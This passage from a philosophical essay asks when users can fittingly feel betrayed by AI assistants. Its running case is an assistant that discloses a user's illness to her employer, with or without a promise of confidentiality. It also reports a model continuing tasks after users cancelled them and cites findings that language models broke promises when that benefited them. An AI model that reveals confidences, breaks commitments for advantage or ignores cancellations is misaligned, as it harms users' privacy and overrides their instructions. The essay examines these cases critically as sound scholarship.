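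The assistant may never have been able to keep its promise. Suppose its memory stores facts about the user, including the illness, but not what it has said to her. When it drafts the message in a new conversation, it has a record of the illness but not of the promise. The promise therefore doesn't make the assistant any more likely to leave the illness out. It might still happen to do so, which is why this isn't quite an empty commitment in Tang and colleagues' sense. A person who knowingly makes a promise like that deceives you when they make it. An assistant with no information about its own memory hasn't knowingly deceived anyone, though a company that knew how the memory worked and let the assistant give such assurances may have.

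Or the assistant may have lost track of the promise, writing as though it weren't there when it is still in the conversation, thirty messages back. Qwen3.5-9B acted in much the same way after Alice had cancelled. When a friend forgets that your secret was a secret, you may feel betrayed, because people tend to remember what matters to them. An assistant's forgetting is weaker evidence that it didn't care. Keeping a record nearly eliminated the error in Qwen3.5-9B, which suggests trouble keeping track rather than indifference to Alice. The user has been let down, perhaps badly, but "betrayed" doesn't seem like the right word.

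In the last case the assistant breaks its promise. It can see the promise, and the user hasn't released it from its commitment, but it mentions her illness anyway to make her request for leave more persuasive. This is plausible, since Tang and colleagues cite research by Jerick Shi and others in which language models broke public promises when doing so was to their advantage. If a manager had written that the user wouldn't mind, and the assistant had believed it, that would be closer to carelessness about whose secret it was.

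Only the deliberately broken promise looks much like betrayal by the assistant itself. An assistant that takes the promise and the likely harm into account when working out what to write might meet Wallbank and Reisner's conditions about knowledge. Their condition that it acted out of a lack of care or respect is much harder to meet. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that nothing matters to current chatbots, the assistant lacks care for the user only in the sense that any appliance does. It would also have to be able to make a commitment, which most of the philosophers in this debate deny. If the company had authorised it to promise confidentiality, the broken promise could be the company's.

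The user sees the same message in all three cases, and may feel equally betrayed. To find out what happened, someone would have to look at the text the assistant had when it wrote to the employer. If the promise wasn't in that text, the assistant couldn't have taken it into account. If it was, they could rerun the task many times with a note at the top that the promise still holds. If the illness then disappears from the message, the assistant had probably lost track of its promise, but if the illness keeps appearing, forgetting is a poor explanation.

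## AI systems whose commitments are implicit

In version B of the disclosed illness, the user told the assistant about her illness and neither of them mentioned confidentiality. The conversation contains no explicit promise, so anyone who thinks that the assistant or its maker owed her silence has to explain where the obligation came from.

### Contracts nobody wrote down

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) draw on Hawley and Tallant to treat all trust in AI as trust that a system will keep a "contract". A contract can cover any behaviour that people find useful, such as sorting medical samples correctly or not discriminating by race. On their definition, you trust a system to keep a contract if you think it can and you accept the risk that it won't. They first allow contracts to be implicit or explicit, but later insist that "the contract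 must be explicit" before anyone can discuss trust in AI. Perhaps they mean only that researchers must state which contract they are studying, even if users never put it into words.

In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) takes the stricter view that contracts are explicit commitments fixed in advance. Typically the designers specify them, test the system against them and retrain it when it falls short. A contract might require the system to keep accuracy above 90 per cent, or to limit false positives to 7.5 per cent across demographic groups. By this standard, version B involves no contract about the illness unless the designers wrote one.

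The strict view suits engineers, who can't test a system against a requirement that nobody has stated, but it would be strange to apply it to people. Israel observes that where monogamy is the norm, a new partner can't claim that faithfulness was an open question just because the couple never discussed it. If unspoken norms can bind a partner, we need a reason to think they can't bind a company that sells an assistant.

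The looser view has a different problem. Jacovi and colleagues call a system trustworthy if it is *capable* of keeping the contract, but a stranger on a train may be capable of keeping your secret without having any commitment to keep it. Jacovi and colleagues add that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer to carry out a prior or expected agreement. But if a contract can be any behaviour that users find useful, users could impose obligations on a company simply by wanting things from it. We still need to know which expectations the company has to meet.

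Jacovi and colleagues offer a good test of whether trust responds to evidence. Suppose a user trusts an assistant to be discreet because its interface looks expensive. If the developer made the assistant less discreet but left the interface alone, she would trust it as much as before. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted, even if the assistant never lets her down. If she trusted it because of how it had behaved, her trust would fall once its behaviour got worse. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, changing how well the system works, and measuring their trust again. The result would show what people's trust depends on, but not whether anyone owed them discretion.

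### Where an unspoken commitment could come from

Among people, a **role** often implies commitments that nobody has to state. A new secretary is expected not to discuss the boss's health, even without promising not to. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, note that someone who gets medical advice from an AI assistant may come to think it is committed to her health, as a doctor is. They regard this expectation as misplaced. One reason to agree is that a secretary's job has a long history and fairly clear limits, whereas the same AI assistant may both write letters and play word games. The assistant's **design function** is also a poor guide to confidentiality, because we can know what a tool is for without knowing what it must not do in the process.

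An assistant's **tone** may suggest a commitment too. Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, argues that people treat compassion and guilt as signs that someone can be trusted. If your car broke down on a deserted road, you would more readily trust a stranger who seemed concerned than one who offered help in a monotone. These signs are usually reliable, since most people who show compassion do care. A chatbot can produce the same expressions without caring, and Masotti calls the resulting mistake the Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap. In one example, a man named Alan tells a chatbot about his troubles, and it replies that it hurts to hear how hard things have been. He begins to trust it as a source of support.

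Suppose the assistant in version B had answered, "I'm so sorry. That must be a lot to carry on your own." This reply would be poor evidence that the assistant cared about her, and it could mislead her about the assistant's feelings. It might still help create a commitment from the company to her, because a company that trains an assistant to sound like a confidant, knowing that people will then confide in it, has encouraged them to rely on its discretion.

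**Past conduct** is good evidence of what a system will do, but a track record isn't a commitment. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B often went ahead with tasks that the person who requested them had cancelled. That record gives you reason to expect the model to ignore the next cancellation, but nobody would say it had committed itself to doing so. The same is true of good conduct. If one assistant reveals private information in 1 per cent of tests and another in 10 per cent, you have more reason to rely on the first. But if both companies advertise a confidential assistant, they have made the same commitment.

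An assistant's record may also be out of date. On Ferrario's account, a retrained system is still the same system if it performs the same function and keeps the same contracts about equally well. If discretion was never one of those contracts, an assistant could lose it in retraining and still count as the same assistant. A user who relied on its record would then wrongly expect it to be discreet.

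### Rules that users have not read

Some developers publish rules for their models, which might seem to supply the missing commitment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls the Model Spec a "public description of how we want our models to behave". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social and professional norms and doing work people can rely on. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reports that the new version also tells the model to use what it knows about a user without revealing private information.

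If the assistant in version B runs on an OpenAI model, it has therefore probably departed from its maker's rules. It is less clear whether OpenAI has broken a commitment. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec is partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models can do. Models fall short of it because training lags behind the text, can't cover every situation, and sometimes teaches the wrong lesson. When OpenAI published the October revision, it again admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

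A railway that publishes a target of running 95 per cent of its trains on time hasn't promised that yours will be on time, but the target suggests that the company is trying to meet it. You could therefore complain if its managers had secretly told drivers to ignore the timetable. OpenAI's rules seem to commit it to a serious effort in the same way, but they don't guarantee that a particular message will leave out a particular illness.

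OpenAI makes firmer statements about its own conduct. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) introduces a set of "red-line principles" with the words "We are committed to upholding". One is that, in its own products such as ChatGPT, OpenAI will never use its instructions to the model to deliberately make it less objective. OpenAI can keep this commitment even if the model sometimes gives a biased answer by mistake. If OpenAI broke the commitment, users would have a much better case for feeling betrayed than if the model had merely missed a target.

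Most users have probably never read any of this. A hospital patient who has never read the confidentiality policy can still fairly complain when a nurse breaks it, but the nurse would have had to keep the patient's secrets even without the policy. If a company's rule goes beyond what users could expect anyway, someone who doesn't know about the rule hasn't relied on it. Wallbank and Reisner also require people to know about a commitment before they can appropriately feel betrayed. On their view, a user who found the rule only after the message had gone out could use it to show that the company had fallen short, and her sense of betrayal might become appropriate only then.

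OpenAI can also rewrite its rules. Mowshowitz reports that in October it left its red-line principles unchanged but moved the rule on controlling side effects from the highest level to one that users can override. The practical effect may be small, but OpenAI didn't need users' permission. Someone who makes you a promise can't release themselves from it without yours. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is even harder to read as a set of commitments. Mowshowitz says it emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, and it is often hard to say what good character requires in a particular case.

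### One record, two conclusions

The user in version A knows what the assistant said it would do, even if she doubts that it will do it. The user in version B has to work out what anyone owes her, and this seems to threaten the idea that she could fittingly feel betrayed after trusting beyond her evidence. The argument goes as follows:

1. A promise shows what someone owes, however doubtful it is that they will do it.
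2. If nobody has said anything, the truster has to infer both what the trusted party owes and what it will do.
3. She infers both from much the same conduct.
4. So if she goes beyond her evidence about what the trusted party will do, she also goes beyond her evidence about what it owes.
5. Her feeling of betrayal then has no basis, because it is fitting only if the trusted party owed her something.

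Step 1 is safe enough between people, although the example of the farmer who fought the locusts shows that a promise can leave its limits unstated. It is less safe for AI systems. If the company alone can make commitments, the words "I won't mention this" show what someone owes only if the company backs them. Version A therefore shares some of version B's uncertainty. Step 2 seems right, as long as "infer" includes the quick, unspoken judgements people make about each other.

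Step 3 is wrong about established roles. Suppose everybody in town knows that a certain doctor gossips. His conduct gives you good reason to expect that he will repeat what you tell him, but his profession is still excellent evidence that he must not. A nurse on her first day has no record, but you know that she too must keep your secrets. The step is more plausible for the neighbour who came to expect daily lifts, because he had little to go on except the driver's past behaviour. AI assistants fall somewhere between the nurse and the driver. They have no established profession, but their makers advertise them, publish rules for them and are subject to the law.

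Simple arithmetic shows when step 4 holds. Suppose a trusted party keeps a share *r* of its commitments to stay silent. The chance that it stays silent is at least *r* times the chance that it has such a commitment, because it may also stay silent for other reasons. The chance that it has the commitment is therefore at most the chance of silence divided by *r*.

A user might see only a 0.3 chance that an assistant will keep quiet about her illness. If it keeps 95 per cent of its commitments, the chance that it is committed to keeping quiet is at most 0.3/0.95, or about 0.32. If it keeps only 40 per cent, the chance could be as high as 0.75. Doubt about what a party will do therefore leads to doubt about what it owes mainly when the party is reliable. You can expect a gossiping doctor to talk and still be sure that he is bound to silence, but if you expect a scrupulous friend to repeat something,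 you must suspect that she doesn't regard it as a secret.

Confidence about what an assistant will do doesn't extend in the same way to how it was designed. Suppose an assistant has sent twenty messages for a user and left her private life out of all of them. If its makers designed it to keep confidences, it leaves private matters out of 99 per cent of messages. If they gave confidentiality no thought, it still leaves them out of 95 per cent, because private matters are seldom relevant. If she starts out thinking these two possibilities equally likely, the twenty messages raise the chance that it was designed for confidentiality from 50 per cent to only about 70 per cent. Yet she can be about 98 per cent sure that the next ordinary message will leave out her private life.

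A request for sick leave differs from ordinary messages because mentioning the illness would help the request. If an assistant that wasn't designed for confidentiality has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning it, the user should lower her estimate of the chance that her assistant will keep it private to about 84 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a perfect record can leave a user unsure what anyone has committed to, and too confident about the one message that matters to her.

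Step 5 is mistaken because a commitment can exist without good evidence of it. Suppose a patient's only evidence that doctors must keep secrets is a film she saw. Her doctor is still bound to keep hers, and if he tells her employer about her illness, she can fittingly feel betrayed. Without better evidence, though, she should be slower to accuse him, since for all she knows he has no such duty.

A more serious worry is that there may be no commitment for the user to discover. Unspoken commitments between people usually rest on conventions that both sides know. If users and developers have no shared understanding of what an assistant may repeat, better evidence won't help the user.

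### Did anyone owe the user silence?

One answer is that the assistant itself did. This could be true even if a chatbot can't make promises, because people can take on unspoken commitments without promising anything. A user could also test whether the assistant understands what confidentiality requires by asking it, in a new conversation, whether a secretary may mention a colleague's illness to an employer. If it said no and gave good reasons, that would be some evidence that it understands.

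But a novelist can know the rules of medical confidentiality well without having patients. The assistant would be bound by those rules only if it had in some sense taken on the job. Baier suggested that in proper trust, the trusted party has had some chance to accept the trust or warn the truster off. The assistant can produce a warning, but its training and instructions largely determine whether it does. Manzini and colleagues hold that AI systems lack the motives and commitments needed to betray anyone. If that is right, feeling betrayed by the assistant isn't fitting in version B. The user in version B also can't cite the assistant's words in support of the feeling, as the user in version A can.

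Kelp and Simion would derive any obligation the assistant has from its function. Suppose its function is to write messages that get users what they ask for. If a message gets the user her leave by mentioning her illness, the assistant has then done what it should. If the designers also meant the assistant to protect her privacy, the message is a malfunction, and she might learn this from the product description or test results. In neither case has the assistant wronged her. A malfunction would give her reason to complain to the people who designed and sold the assistant, and her sense of betrayal could be fitting only towards them.

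The company is a better candidate. It offered her a personal assistant, gave it a memory and let it send messages on her behalf, knowing that the assistant would learn private things. Like the driver who said "See you tomorrow" every evening, the company encouraged her to rely on something. It plausibly owes her reasonable care to stop the assistant from passing on what users tell it in confidence. It can't owe her a perfect record, because nobody knows how to build an assistant that never makes a mistake.

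Manzini and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that could help a user judge whether a company deserves her trust: how it designs the assistant, how it operates, and how outsiders oversee it. She might look for safety tests before release, monitoring afterwards, and independent audits. They describe such evidence as a signal of trustworthiness, not proof of it.

If the company's testers had warned that the assistant revealed illnesses and the company released it anyway, the user could fittingly feel betrayed by the company. She could also fittingly feel betrayed if the company had trained the assistant to write persuasive messages without caring what they disclosed. If the company had tested the assistant carefully and hers was one of a few failures, she would have been let down and could reasonably demand an apology and a repair, but it would be hard to show that the company had betrayed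 her.

Manzini and colleagues give an example that fits this answer even better. A user thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Nobody told her that it would ignore such payments, but a company that presents something as *your* assistant implies that it will work for you. The deliberate favouritism is therefore about as clear a betrayal of an unspoken commitment as one could expect from an AI product. OpenAI has explicitly made a similar commitment, saying that it intends to optimise its models' responses for users' benefit and not for revenue.

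Sometimes it is unclear which company that is. One firm may build the model, another may turn it into an assistant, and the user's employer may supply it. An employee should probably expect less confidentiality from an assistant that her employer gave her for work. Otherwise, the firm that offered it to her as a personal assistant is the obvious place to start, since that offer encouraged her to confide in it.

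### Losing a companion

Some users feel betrayed because they have become attached to an AI system, as Kirton's account would predict. In 2023 the owner of Replika, an AI companion app, removed features that let users role-play romantic and sexual relationships with their companions. Masotti cites reports of great distress among users. The owner claims the app has more than 10 million users, so distress among even a small share of them would affect many people.

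Something similar happened when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Many users protested, including some who had thought of GPT-4o as a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that OpenAI would give plenty of notice if it ever withdrew the model. OpenAI withdrew it in February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date.

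People can become attached to a system while knowing quite well what it is, so users like these need not have believed anything foolish. Masotti describes experiments in which people were polite to computers about the computers' own performance while denying that computers had feelings. He also cites a 2023 survey by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, though, in which 67 per cent of participants thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience.

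It makes sense for a person to grieve when she loses an AI companion she talked to every day, because it mattered to her, but betrayal requires more than loss. If the company sold subscriptions by offering a lasting partner, it encouraged people to build part of their lives around one, and it owed them at least honesty about how easily the companion could change. If it said from the start that the companion was an experiment and might disappear, a user could be just as heartbroken but would have much less reason to complain.

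Ferrario's account of identity helps to explain why a company and its users may disagree about such changes. If the designers' contracts concern accuracy, safety and uptime, an updated companion that meets them is the same system as before. A user who fell in love with its old manner may feel that the company has replaced her partner with a stranger. They disagree partly about whether the company ever committed to preserving that manner.

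Altman's statement about GPT-4o changed what users could expect. In August 2025, they had to argue that OpenAI should have known how much the model meant to them. By February 2026, they could cite his public assurance that they would get "plenty" of notice, and argue about whether two weeks counted.

In version B, attachment could explain why the message devastated one user and only annoyed another. If the assistant's maker had treated both users alike, it owed them the same thing, and neither has a better claim than the other to have been betrayed.

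### Saying it in advance

Jacovi and colleagues recommend that developers state their contracts, so that users don't assume ones that the developer never meant to keep. An assistant could respond to the news of the illness with, "I'll leave this out of messages to other people unless you tell me to include it." The company would then be obliged to keep the promise it had authorised the assistant to make, and the user could cite those words if the company knowingly let the assistant ignore them. There would also have to be some way for the promise to affect later messages, or it would be another empty one.

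This is good advice for the next user, but it doesn't determine what the company owed this one. A company shouldn't be able to avoid all unspoken commitments just by never stating any. A list of contracts also can't cover every situation in which a user might want discretion. For example, an assistant that keeps a user's illness out of letters may still book her hospital appointment in a calendar that her colleagues can see.

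A company could also explicitly warn users that the assistant may repeat anything they tell it. A clear warning at the right moment would weaken a later complaint of betrayal. A line in the terms of service would weaken it much less, especially if the assistant still sounded like a confidant. Masotti doubts that even constant reminders would much change how people respond to chatbots. He quotes a 2001 study in which researchers showed children the inner workings of a robot called Cog and explained how it tracked their eyes and copied their movements. Within minutes the children were again treating it as a playmate. He accepts that children may differ from adults, but a company that knows its warnings don't work can't rely on them to cancel the expectations its product creates.

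Masotti considers another remedy, making a system's behaviour match the feelings it expresses. If an assistant sounded protective only when it would actually protect the user's secrets, people who relied on its tone would at least be relying on something accurate. But the same expression can signal different things in different cultures. Enthusiasm, for example, may lead American users to trust a system more without having that effect in Japan. The owner can also change or shut down the system at any time, so the guarantee would have to come from the owner.

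A simpler option for the message to the employer is for the assistant to show the user its draft and ask whether she wants to mention her illness. Mowshowitz reports that under OpenAI's revised Spec, the model should check when it expects that people might not endorse their own request on reflection. Asking would have prevented the disclosure without anyone having to settle what the assistant or its maker owed her. But an assistant is useful largely for what it can do without asking, and a user who has to approve every sentence is no longer trusting it with much.
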